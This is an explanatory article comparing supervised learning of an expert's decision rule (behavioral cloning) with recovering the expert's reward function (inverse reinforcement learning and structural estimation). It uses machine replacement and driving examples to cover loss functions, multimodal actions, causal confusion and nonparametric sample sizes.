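# Learning an expert's decision rule by supervised learning versus recovering the expert's reward function

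## What is a decision rule, and what is a reward function?

A decision rule gives the probability that a decision maker will take each available action in each situation they may face. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing the action's immediate payoff to the decision maker. With some added assumptions, a reward function can explain why someone follows a particular decision rule.

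With a record of an expert's decisions, such as a maintenance log or a few hours of recorded driving, a researcher can try to learn either the expert's decision rule or the reward function. Learning the decision rule is a prediction problem. Supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that fits a function to labeled examples, treats each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as its label. Learning the reward function means inferring from the expert's choices the payoffs that would have made them sensible. Economists call this structural estimation, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It is harder than learning the decision rule because the record contains actions but no payoffs. Inferring the payoffs requires an assumption about how the expert turns payoffs into choices, and even then many reward functions may fit the same behavior.

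### The parts of a decision problem

Both fields describe the expert's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition law and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust (2026) use this definition in their survey of the two literatures, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The *state*, s, is everything about the situation that is relevant to the decision and to what happens next. In chess it is roughly the position on the board. "Markov" means that once the present state and the action are known, the earlier history does not help predict the next state. The *transition law*, p(s′|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. It covers whatever the decision maker does not control, such as wear, weather or an opponent's reply.

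The *reward function*, r(s,a), gives the immediate payoff. Chess has an unusually simple one: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most tasks have no such scoring rule. Rawat and Rust cite an example from earlier work on robots: nobody knows quite what reward to write down for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. People who do these tasks well can still demonstrate them, which is a large part of the appeal of learning from experts.

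The *discount factor*, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much next period's payoffs count relative to this period's. Payoffs two periods away are multiplied by β², and so on. With β = 0.9, a dollar ten periods from now is worth about 35 cents today, and a dollar in every period forever, starting now, is worth 10 dollars.

These five things define the problem. A decision rule, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and it may be good or bad. A rule that always takes the same action in a given state is the special case in which that action has probability 1.

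### A machine to keep or replace

For example, an operator runs one machine, which is either new or worn. Each period the operator keeps it or replaces it. Whatever the machine's current condition, the operator will have a worn machine next period after keeping it and a new one after replacing it. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Next state | How often the operator does it |
|---|---|---|---|
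| New | Keep | Worn | 90% |
| New | Replace | New | 10% |
| Worn | Keep | Worn | 50% |
| Worn | Replace | New | 50% |

The last column is the decision rule. The two probabilities in each state add up to one, so the probability of replacement in each state is enough to specify the rule. The operator replaces a new machine 10% of the time and a worn one 50% of the time.

The rule and the transition law together also determine how often each state occurs. In a typical stretch of 1,400 periods, the machine is new in 500 and worn in 900. The operator replaces it in 50 of the periods when it is new and 450 of those when it is worn. These 500 replacements lead to 500 periods with a new machine, so the proportions stay the same. A log of the 1,400 periods would show every state and action, but not what a worn machine costs to run, what a replacement costs, or how much the operator minds the disruption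 of installing one. Nobody has recorded these quantities, whose negatives make up the reward function.

### How a reward becomes a decision rule

Before anyone can reason from choices back to rewards, they need to see the forward direction. The link is the *action value*, Q(s,a), which is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β × Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

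The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of being in state s′ and choosing the best actions from then on, which is the highest Q among the actions available there. V and Q are defined in terms of each other, but for any β below 1 exactly one set of values satisfies both definitions. The best action in each state is the one with the highest Q.

Suppose a new machine costs nothing to run, a worn one costs $1,200 a period, and replacing either costs $1,900 instead of that period's running cost. An operator who considered only the current period would never replace a machine, since $1,200 is less than $1,900. We can take "never replace" as a first guess and calculate its value. Under this rule, a worn machine costs $1,200 every period forever, so its value at β = 0.9 is −$12,000. A new machine costs nothing for one period and is then worn, so its value is 0.9 × −$12,000,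 or −$10,800.

Now check whether a different action would do better. Replacing a worn machine costs $1,900 and leads to a new one, for a total of −1,900 + 0.9 × −10,800 = −$11,620. That beats −$12,000, so the guess was wrong and the operator should replace worn machines. (Replacing a new machine also comes to −$11,620, which is worse than the −$10,800 from keeping it.) The improved rule is to keep a new machine and replace a worn one. Under it a worn machine has a value of −$10,000 and a new one −$9,000, and the action values are these:

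| State | Q if kept | Q if replaced | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | −$9,000 | −$10,000 | Keep |
| Worn | −$10,200 | −$10,000 | Replace |

No change of action improves on this rule, so it is optimal. Evaluating a rule, improving it and repeating until nothing changes is called policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960.

This decision rule depends on the transition law and the discount factor as well as the reward. An operator with the same costs but a discount factor below about 0.58 would keep worn machines, because part of the savings from a replacement arrives next period. If the supplier delivered only worn machines, no operator with these costs would pay $1,900 for one at any discount factor. Anyone who wants to recover the reward from the rule therefore has to know or assume the transition law and the discount factor.

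This calculation gives a rule that never replaces new machines and always replaces worn ones, but the operator replaces new machines 10% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time. Changing the costs would not bring the rule much closer to the operator's behavior, because an optimal rule of this kind rarely takes different actions for machines in the same condition.

Real records have the same feature. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied when the head of maintenance at the Madison, Wisconsin bus company replaced engines, and found that the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. No single mileage threshold can explain that range. Rust's explanation was that the head of maintenance also had information that the mileage log left out. For example, a driver might report that a bus was running smoothly, or every bay in the workshop might be full. These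 facts are part of the state, but only the decision maker observes them, so a choice that the full state determines looks random to anyone who has only the mileage log. Likewise, the operator of the small machine may hear a rattle that the labels "new" and "worn" don't record. Under a standard assumption about the unobserved part of the state, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its suitably scaled value. Rawat and Rust show that the same formula arises in machine learning when the agent is given a direct preference for varying its actions.

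So the $1,200 and $1,900 are not the operator's costs. The operator's costs, whatever they are, have to be compatible with 10% and 50%.

### Where the two aims come from

Interest in copying a skilled person's decisions came out of engineering. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a small neural network that took in a camera image and laser range readings of the road and put out a steering direction. It drove a converted van along a 400-meter wooded path at half a meter per second. The 1988 network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct turn, and training on a human driver was only a plan, though surveys often cite the network as the first success of learning from an expert. Two years later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the network could learn to drive in under five minutes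 by watching a person and now reached speeds of up to 20 miles per hour.

*Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* (Urbančič and Bratko, 1995) credits the name "behavioural cloning" for this kind of learning to the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie. He proposed the approach because skilled operators often cannot put their skill into words, so nobody can program it from their account. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a version in which a learning program turns operators' logged data into a control strategy. It also reports that the early clones were brittle and hard to understand.

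Operations researchers had long started from known costs and derived the best replacement schedule. Rust worked on what a footnote calls the "inverse" problem, using 8,156 monthly observations on 104 buses to infer the costs. The company replaced the engines of its newer buses on average 57,600 miles sooner than those of its 1975 buses, although a replacement for the newer ones cost about a quarter more. A decision rule fitted to these records would reproduce this pattern without explaining it. Rust's estimates suggest that the maintenance chief saw the monthly upkeep of a newer bus as rising by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine, compared with $1.70 for an older one, which would explain the earlier replacements. That explanation holds only if the chief really was minimizing expected discounted costs, as the method assumes.

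Computer scientists came to the inverse problem about a decade later. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They gave two motives: to help a machine acquire a skill from a demonstrator, and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing. The problem is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and finds good behavior by trial and error. Rawat and Rust describe the origins of the two literatures as independent, but Russell (1998), in *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, the short paper that first posed the problem under its present name, already cites Rust and another economist, Thomas Sargent. Control theory had a still older version, which Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective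 on Imitation Learning*, trace to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on "inverse optimal control".

### Two vocabularies for the same things

Since the fields grew up mostly apart, they have different words for nearly everything.

| Meaning | Economics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each action in each state | Conditional choice probability, "reduced form" | Policy |
| Estimating those probabilities from data | Reduced-form estimation | Behavioral cloning, imitation learning |
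| Immediate payoff of an action | Utility | Reward |
| Immediate payoff plus discounted future | Choice-specific value | Q-function |
| Inferring payoffs from choices | Structural estimation | Inverse reinforcement learning |

The branch of structural estimation that matches IRL is called dynamic discrete choice. It is "dynamic" because today's action affects tomorrow's state, and "discrete" because the decision maker picks from a finite list of actions.

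Some of these terms can mislead readers who move between the two fields. To an economist, a "policy" is usually something a government does, such as a tax, which is a good reason to prefer "decision rule". Rawat and Rust use "imitation learning" narrowly, for copying behavior without inferring preferences, and contrast it with IRL. Osa and colleagues use it for all learning from demonstrations, with behavioral cloning and IRL as its two branches. "Reduced form" also has a broader meaning than the table suggests. Rawat and Rust apply it to the decision rule itself, but economists also use it for any model that summarizes behavior without deriving it from preferences, such as a regression of the number of engines replaced on the price of an engine.

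The pairing still holds for what matters most, each approach's assumptions about the expert. Reduced-form estimation and behavioral cloning do not assume that the expert is rational or even competent. The machine operator's 10% and 50% describe the operator's behavior even if the operator is careless or tosses a coin for every worn machine. Structural estimation and IRL assume that the same two numbers come from someone choosing in pursuit of a goal, and the accuracy of the costs they infer depends on how well that assumption holds.

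## What does supervised learning recover from an expert's decisions?

Supervised learning finds the prediction with the smallest average loss, where the loss is the penalty for missing the expert's action. The loss function determines which feature of the expert's behavior is recovered. One common loss function recovers the expert's average action, which may be something the expert would never do, while another recovers the full decision rule. With any loss function, the result also depends on what the record of the expert's decisions contains.

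### Minimizing an average loss

Behavioral cloning starts from n recorded pairs, each made up of a state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the expert took there. Training searches a class of candidate rules for the rule f with the lowest average loss:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss function. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimization. The "risk" is the expected loss on new cases, and the average loss over the record estimates it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the most basic version, in which the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so training finds the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the record.

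The class of candidates may be a table with one entry per state, a linear formula or every possible setting of a neural network. Foster and colleagues assume that the class contains the expert's rule, a condition they call realizability. If it doesn't, training can at best find the candidate with the lowest loss. For example, if a driver brakes hard below a certain distance and not at all above it, a straight line fitted to the driver's data will be wrong at most distances, however much data there is.

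With unlimited data, the average loss over the record equals the expected loss over the states the expert visits and the actions they take there. If the model class is also flexible enough for the prediction in each state to vary independently of the others, training minimizes the loss in each state separately. We can therefore consider a single state and find which prediction has the lowest expected loss, given the expert's action probabilities there.

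### The target of each loss function

Suppose skilled drivers meet an obstacle in the middle of the road. They steer left (−1) 60% of the time and right (+1) 40% of the time, and both are safe. A steering value of 0 means driving straight into the obstacle.

*Squared loss* is (a − x)² for a prediction x and an actual action a. Its expected value is the variance of the drivers' actions plus (x − m)², where m is the mean action. The variance does not depend on x, so the best prediction is the mean, which is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2.

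*Absolute loss* is |a − x|. Moving x slightly to the right brings it closer to every action on its right and farther from every action on its left by the same amount. This lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies to the right, so the best prediction is the median, which here is −1.

*Zero-one loss* is 0 if the prediction matches the action and 1 if it doesn't. Its expected value is the probability of being wrong, 1 − π(x|s), so the best prediction is the most frequent action, which here is also −1. This loss makes sense only for a finite list of actions. Because it is hard to minimize directly, practitioners usually train with a smoother loss and then pick the most probable action.

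| Prediction | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (left) | 1.60 | **0.80** | **0.40** |
| −0.2 (nearly straight) | **0.96** | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0 (straight) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +1 (right) | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Steering almost straight at the obstacle has a lower average squared loss than either safe action. More data will not help, because it only brings the prediction closer to −0.2.

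Absolute and zero-one loss give a safe action in this case, but that action doesn't show that some drivers went right. A small change in the split can also reverse the action, since both losses would give +1 instead of −1 if 49% of drivers went left and 51% went right. At exactly 50/50, every value between −1 and +1 minimizes the absolute loss, including straight ahead.

With *log loss*, the model assigns a probability q(a|s) to every action instead of naming one, and the loss is −log q(a|s) for the action the expert took. The expected loss is lowest when q equals the expert's own probabilities, in this case 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, that minimum is 0.673. A model that assigns 50/50 has an expected loss of 0.693, and one that assigns 90/10 has 0.984. A model that assigns 100% to the left has an infinite expected loss, because 40% of the drivers took an action to which it assigned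 zero probability.

Squared loss recovers the whole rule of the machine operator, who replaces 10% of new machines and 50% of worn ones. If "keep" is 0 and "replace" is 1, the mean action is 0.1 for a new machine and 0.5 for a worn one, which are the operator's replacement probabilities. The drivers' rule can also be recovered from the mean if we know that they only ever steer −1 or +1, since a mean of −0.2 implies that they steer −1 60% of the time and +1 40% of the time. Averaging causes errors when someone carries out the average as if it were an action.

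Zero-one loss does worse on the machine data. Keeping every new machine minimizes the loss, but keeping and replacing worn machines give the same loss. A copy that never replaces anything and a copy that replaces every worn machine both mispredict 500 of the 1,400 recorded periods. A perfect copy of the decision rule, which replaces machines at random with exactly the operator's probabilities, would score worst of the three, with about 540 mispredictions. About 90 of these would be with a new machine and 450 with a worn one.

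### Log loss as a distance from the expert's rule

Even a perfect copy has some log loss, because nobody can predict a random choice with certainty. What matters is the excess over the loss of the expert's own rule. In a single state this is

−Σ π(a|s) log q(a|s) + Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / q(a|s)]

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's probabilities π to the model's probabilities q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree on every action. (This follows from log x ≤ x − 1, with x = q/π.) Averaging both sides over the states, weighted by how often the expert visits them, shows that the excess log loss equals the average KL divergence. Minimizing log loss therefore minimizes the average KL divergence. This is the standard training objective in the theory of behavioral cloning that Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026)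 develop in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*.

The machine operator's own rule has an average log loss of 0.562. A copy that replaces the machine 500 times in 1,400 (35.7%), regardless of its condition, has a log loss of 0.652, which is 0.090 higher. The KL divergence between the two rules is 0.176 when the machine is new and 0.043 when it is worn. Averaged over the 500 periods with a new machine and the 900 with a worn one, the divergence equals the 0.090 difference in log loss.

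In practice nobody knows the 0.562 beforehand, so a log loss of 0.6 could come from an excellent copy of an erratic expert or a poor copy of a consistent one. The average also weights each state by how often the expert visits it, so an excess loss of zero determines the expert's rule only in the states that occur in the record.

### When the actions are continuous

Log loss recovers the whole distribution only if the model can represent it. Real steering angles vary continuously, so the model has to output a probability density, and the simplest choice is a bell curve. If its width σ is fixed, the log loss is (a − x)²/2σ² plus a constant, so minimizing it is the same as minimizing squared loss and again gives −0.2. If training can also adjust the width, the fitted curve for the drivers has mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.98. About 38% of the actions drawn from it lie between −0.5 and +0.5,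 where no driver steered.

*Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) reviews the main ways robotics researchers get around this. A model can divide the range of actions into bins or clusters and predict a probability for each, with a small correction inside the chosen one. It can combine several weighted bell curves. It can also learn an energy function, which scores every possible action and gives lower scores to those the expert favors, and then search for a low-scoring action. On one task that involved inserting a part with a 1-millimeter tolerance, an energy model succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for squared-loss regression, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

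*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies a method from image generation to robot actions. During training, the program adds random noise of varying strength to the expert's actions. A network receives the noisy action, the noise strength and the robot's observation, and learns to predict the noise. To choose an action, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps.

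The network trains with squared loss, so it also learns an average, but this average depends on the noisy action as well as on the state. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noisy value is −0.5, the driver's action was almost certainly −1, and the best estimate of it is −0.98. If the noisy value is +0.5, the best estimate is +0.95. The estimate is close to −0.2 only when the noise is so strong that the noisy value gives almost no information about the action. As the robot removes noise, the value moves toward −1 or +1, and later estimates move it further in the same direction. With exact estimates and small enough steps, 60% of the runs end at −1 and 40% at +1.

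*MARS Policy* (2026) gives the same explanation for flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to actions. The velocities are averages, but different random starting points lead to different actions. Chi and colleagues also cite a result that connects the noise-prediction loss to a bound on the KL divergence, so training with that loss approximates training with log loss.

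Even with the right probabilities at each instant, a robot that draws "left" or "right" afresh ten times a second may jitter in front of the obstacle. Chi and colleagues therefore have the network predict a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before planning again. Carrying out eight worked best on most of the tasks they tested.

### Does averaging cause failures in practice?

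In the clearest test, Datres and colleagues had a surgical robot grasp a piece of artificial bowel on one side or the other of an area that it must not touch, such as a tumor. They recorded 45 demonstrations on each side. A regression policy, which predicts a single sequence of actions, steered into the forbidden area in all 20 trials. A flow-matching policy trained on the same demonstrations succeeded in 19 of 20. Absolute loss would not have reliably kept the regression policy out of the forbidden area either, because when the demonstrations are split evenly, every point between the two sides is a median.

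Another policy in the experiment used only one of the two sides and still succeeded 17 times out of 20. So the robot had to avoid the middle, but it did not need the whole distribution to do its job.

A better-known result is weaker evidence on this point. Chi and colleagues report that their diffusion policy pushed a T-shaped block into place in 95% of real-world trials, while the best versions of two earlier methods succeeded in 20% and 0%. But both earlier methods, a combination of bell curves and an energy model, can also represent several actions, so their failures must have had some other cause. They mention unstable training and a tendency to get stuck where the demonstrator had paused.

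In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) doubt that avoiding averaging explains much of the success of such policies. They compared flow matching with regression on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The two methods performed about equally well on most tasks, and flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful that demanded high precision. They then replaced the flow policy's random action with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had learned two separate actions, the average would have fallen between them and success should have dropped sharply. But success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block-pushing task and from 80% to 76% on the tool-hanging task.

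They also collected new demonstrations for the tool task from a policy with no randomness, so there was nothing to average. Flow matching still did better, 72% to 64%. They attribute its advantage to refining an action in several steps, with noise added during training. A simple two-step policy they built with those features did about as well.

These findings can be reconciled. Pan and colleagues agree that regression predicts an action between the two when the data contain two actions for the same observation, but they rarely found such data. A robot's observations have many dimensions, so two demonstrations seldom pass through nearly the same observation and then diverge. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct actions per state in five standard sets of simulated tasks and found averages between 1.0 and 1.2. For the bowel demonstrations, the estimate over a 30-step horizon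 was about 2.3. Averaging is therefore a serious problem when experts choose different actions at the same observation, but most benchmarks hardly test for it.

One good action per state is usually enough for building a robot, but learning an expert's decision rule also requires learning how often the expert takes each action in each state. A copy that keeps every new machine misses the 10% that the operator replaces, and anyone who later wants to infer costs from the operator's choices will need that number.

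### What the record has to contain

The derivations above use only the frequencies of actions in each state, so they hold for any expert, competent or not.

There is a condition, though: the recorded state has to contain whatever the expert used to decide. If the expert also used some unrecorded information z, the best possible prediction from the record is an average over it:

π(a|s) = Σ p(z|s) π(a|s,z)

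Suppose that half of all worn machines rattle in any given period, and that the operator replaces exactly those. If the log doesn't record rattling, it shows only that the operator replaces worn machines 50% of the time. A copy with an excess log loss of zero will replace worn machines at random, at the same rate as the operator. In a quarter of cases it will keep a worn machine that rattles, and in another quarter it will replace one that does not. Testing the copy on unseen log entries would not expose the problem, because its probabilities are exactly right given what the log records.

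A policy that represents the whole distribution of an expert's actions does not make up for information missing from the observation, and can do worse than one that always picks the most common action. Datres and colleagues list three reasons why demonstrations may contain different actions for the same observation: experts have different styles, several actions are equally good, or the observation omits something that influenced the expert. Sampling an action from the distribution is safe in the first two cases but can be dangerous in the third. Suppose drivers went left or right depending on oncoming traffic that the camera did not capture, and only one side was open each time. If they went left 60% of the time, a policy that samples left and right in the same proportions, without seeing the traffic, picks the blocked side in 48% of cases. A policy that always goes left picks it in 40%.

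### When more information makes the copy worse

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that recording more inputs for the model can make it perform worse. This can happen even with past observations and actions, which are attractive inputs because they often contain some of what the expert knew.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a human driver, the light predicts braking very well. A model whose input includes the dashboard can reach a low loss by learning "brake when the light is on" instead of "brake for pedestrians". When that model drives, it does not brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. The light then stays off because the model has not braked. A model whose input leaves out the dashboard has to use the pedestrian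 and drives well.

The small machine example has the same ambiguity. A machine is new exactly when the operator replaced the last one in the previous period. So the rule "replace 10% of new machines and 50% of worn ones" and the rule "replace 10% of the time after a replacement and 50% of the time after keeping" have the same loss on any log. They also act identically until a supplier delivers a worn machine, which the first rule replaces half the time and the second only 10% of the time. The car is a worse case because the light is correlated with danger only while a human who can see the danger controls the brake, so the correlation breaks as soon as the learned policy takes over.

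To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol in the corner of the screen. The tasks were driving an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a simulated one-legged robot and playing three Atari games. All the networks had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. With enough demonstrations, the networks without the previous action approached the expert's score. Those with it needed many more demonstrations or never approached that score. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the held-back actions better but played worse.

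They added the previous action deliberately, which leaves open whether the problem occurs naturally. For this they turn to results from an earlier driving simulation by Dequan Wang and colleagues, in which one policy saw the car's recent path and another did not:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
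| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the human driver better but had about twice as many collisions. This fits the proposed explanation but does not prove it, since the comparison does not show which input the policy relied on. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the version of this problem that involves past actions the copycat problem. Experts tend to repeat their previous action, so a model that can infer that action from past observations may learn just to repeat it.

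### Getting around confusion and missing information

A record of an expert's decisions is often not enough to distinguish a cause of the expert's action from something that merely accompanied it. One solution is to experiment. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, which gave them a policy for every subset. They then ran some of these policies in the task and kept the inputs that went with high scores. On the hill-climbing task and the one-legged robot, a few tens of runs recovered most of the lost performance and identified the correct inputs. In another version, they asked the expert what to do in states where the policies chose different actions. This helped on the same two tasks but not on the Atari games. The first version needs a score and the second needs an expert who can answer questions, neither of which a record of decisions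 provides.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the experimenter's ability to choose the state in which each demonstration begins to decide which inputs to hide from the model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert. They have tested it on two small simulated control tasks.

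Other methods are needed when information is missing altogether. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a program trained without data on the season may predict that higher prices increase sales. Economists deal with this by using an instrumental variable, such as the cost of fuel, which affects sales only through the price.

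Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, apply instrumental variables to copying an expert. They separate hidden variables that the expert can see from noise that neither the expert nor the copy can see but that affects both the states and the actions. They use the history of each run both as evidence of what the expert saw and as the instrument that filters out the noise. This works only if the earlier history is unrelated to the present noise, which the data cannot fully confirm.

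*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) starts instead from a diagram of which variables influence which, and uses it to work out what the copy should take into account. In test environments with hidden influences on the expert, every method that ignored those influences failed to learn meaningful behavior, while the paper's methods sometimes did better than the expert. Using them in a real application would require a correct diagram.

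No general solution has emerged. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including robots that base their actions on the camera's position and ignore the instruction. Researchers also disagree about the cause. The paper notes that one earlier work attributed the problem to the unfamiliar states that a copy's own actions lead it into, rather than to causal confusion. So far, each case has needed either its own fix or the burdensome step of asking the expert for help while the copy is running. In the paper's setting, part of the model can match its training target perfectly by copying one of its inputs, so no number of additional demonstrations would remove the shortcut.

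## How much data does it take to estimate a decision rule without assuming its form?

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing log loss recovers the expert's rule in every state the expert visits. Real records are finite, but if a problem has only a small number of states, a few hundred visits to each give good estimates. If several continuous variables describe the state, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, unless the rule has some simplifying structure.

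An analyst can get by with much less data by assuming a formula, such as a replacement probability that rises in a straight line with wear, and estimating its few coefficients. But if the formula is wrong, a longer record won't correct it, as with the straight line fitted to a driver's sudden braking. *Nonparametric* estimators, which Györfi (2018) reviews in *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions*, do not fix the formula in advance.

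### Counting actions in each state

The simplest nonparametric estimator is a frequency:

π̂(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and N(s,a) is the number of those visits in which the expert took action a. If the true probability that the expert takes action a in state s is p, the standard error of the frequency N(s,a)/N(s) is √(p(1 − p)/N(s)).

The machine operator replaces 10% of new machines, so 100 visits to the new machine give a standard error of 3 percentage points, and an estimate of 7% or 13% would not be unusual. For the worn machine, which the operator replaces half the time, 100 visits give a standard error of 5 points, because a 50/50 choice varies the most. Reducing the standard error to 1 point requires 900 visits to the new machine and 2,500 to the worn one.

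Rare actions may also be missing from the data. After ten visits to a new machine, there is a 35% chance that the operator has not replaced it once, which makes the estimated probability zero. The log loss then becomes infinite at the first replacement. A zero also can't be used to recover rewards from choices, since that calculation uses the logarithms of the probabilities. A common fix is to add one imaginary record of each action, which turns 0 out of 10 into 1 out of 12, or 8%. This pulls every estimate toward 50%, which adds a small systematic error but makes the estimates less erratic.

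### Borrowing from similar states

Counting works poorly when states rarely repeat. Suppose the log records wear as a number from 0 (new) to 1 (fully worn), and the operator's replacement probability rises evenly from 10% to 50% along that scale. No two machines have exactly the same wear, so each state is visited at most once and every observed frequency is 0% or 100%. Other estimators avoid this problem by pooling records from different states.

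A *kernel estimator* takes a weighted average over nearby records:

π̂(a|s) = Σ K((s − sᵢ)/h) × 1[aᵢ = a] / Σ K((s − sᵢ)/h)

The term 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if the expert took action a in record i and 0 otherwise. The kernel K gives more weight to records close to s, and the bandwidth h sets what counts as close. In the simplest version, K is 1 within distance h and 0 beyond it, so the estimate is the share of replacements among machines with similar wear.

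A *nearest-neighbor estimator* averages the k closest records, however far away they are. Its neighborhood is narrow where records are dense and wide where they are sparse.

A *series estimator* adds up fixed functions of the state, such as powers of wear or waves of increasing frequency, and chooses the weights that give the lowest loss. Because the sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, analysts often use it to model the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result to a probability. The curve can't bend much with few terms, but with as many terms as records it can pass through every data point and so fit the noise.

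A neural network also minimizes a loss, but training adjusts both the functions and their weights. In the common ReLU network, each unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network's scores are made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and training moves the kinks. A final softmax step turns the scores into probabilities.

### How wide should the neighborhood be?

Suppose the log has 1,000 records spread evenly over the wear scale, and an analyst estimates the replacement probability of a brand-new machine from all machines with wear below h. The true answer is 10%. The errors below are in percentage points:

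| Bandwidth h | Records used | Bias | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.1 |

A wide window biases the estimate upward because it includes worn machines, which the operator replaces more often. A narrow window contains few records, so the estimate has high variance. The expected squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, is lowest here at a bandwidth of about 0.1.

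Györfi demonstrates the same trade-off on 200 simulated points, scattered around a known curve over the range from −1 to 1. The table gives the average squared error for three settings of each estimator:

| Estimator | Too narrow | About right | Too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in cells of width 0.03, 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Kernel with bandwidth 0.03, 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
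| Nearest neighbors with k = 3, 12 and 50 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

At a good setting the three methods are about equally accurate, so the choice of width matters more than the choice of method.

With real data, analysts do not know the true curve, so they choose the width by *cross-validation*. For each candidate width, they predict every record from all the others, and they keep the width with the lowest average loss. A simpler method fits the estimator on half of the data and compares widths on the other half. Györfi shows that, for bounded data, the simpler method achieves the best possible rate of improvement for the kind of rule described next, even though the analyst does not know how steeply the rule changes.

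### Why each extra variable is so expensive

Nearest-neighbor averages converge to the true rule for practically any expert, as long as the number of neighbors, k, grows without bound but shrinks as a fraction of the record. But for any estimator, some rules make convergence arbitrarily slow, so a useful estimate of how much data is needed requires an assumption about how smooth the rule is. A weak assumption is that the rule is *Lipschitz*, meaning that the probability of an action differs between two states by at most a constant times the distance between them.

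We can estimate how the number of records needed grows with the number of variables by counting cells. Suppose d variables describe the state, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and we want an error of about 0.1. Ignoring constants, the probability varies by about 0.1 within a cell whose sides are 0.1 long, and 100 records in a cell keep the sampling error to about 0.1. There are 10^d such cells, so we need 100 × 10^d records, which is 10,000 for two variables and a trillion for ten. For a general error ε, the same argument gives ε^(−d) cells with ε^(−2) records each. With n records, the root-mean-square error is therefore of order n^(−1/(2+d)).

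A cleverer estimator cannot improve on this rate for Lipschitz rules in general. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, proved that the best possible error is of order n^(−p/(2p+d)), where p measures the smoothness of the function and is 1 in the Lipschitz case. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, did the same for the overall error across states. Smoother rules need less data, as these sample sizes for an error of 0.1 show:

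| Number of variables | Lipschitz rule (p = 1) | Smoother rule (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 300 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

These figures leave out constants and describe the hardest rules of each kind. In the wear example, the error from 1,000 records is 3.8 points, compared with 10 from the formula, because the operator's probability changes by only 0.4 over the whole scale. But a smaller constant does not change the exponent, so halving the error for a Lipschitz rule with ten variables still takes 4,096 times as much data.

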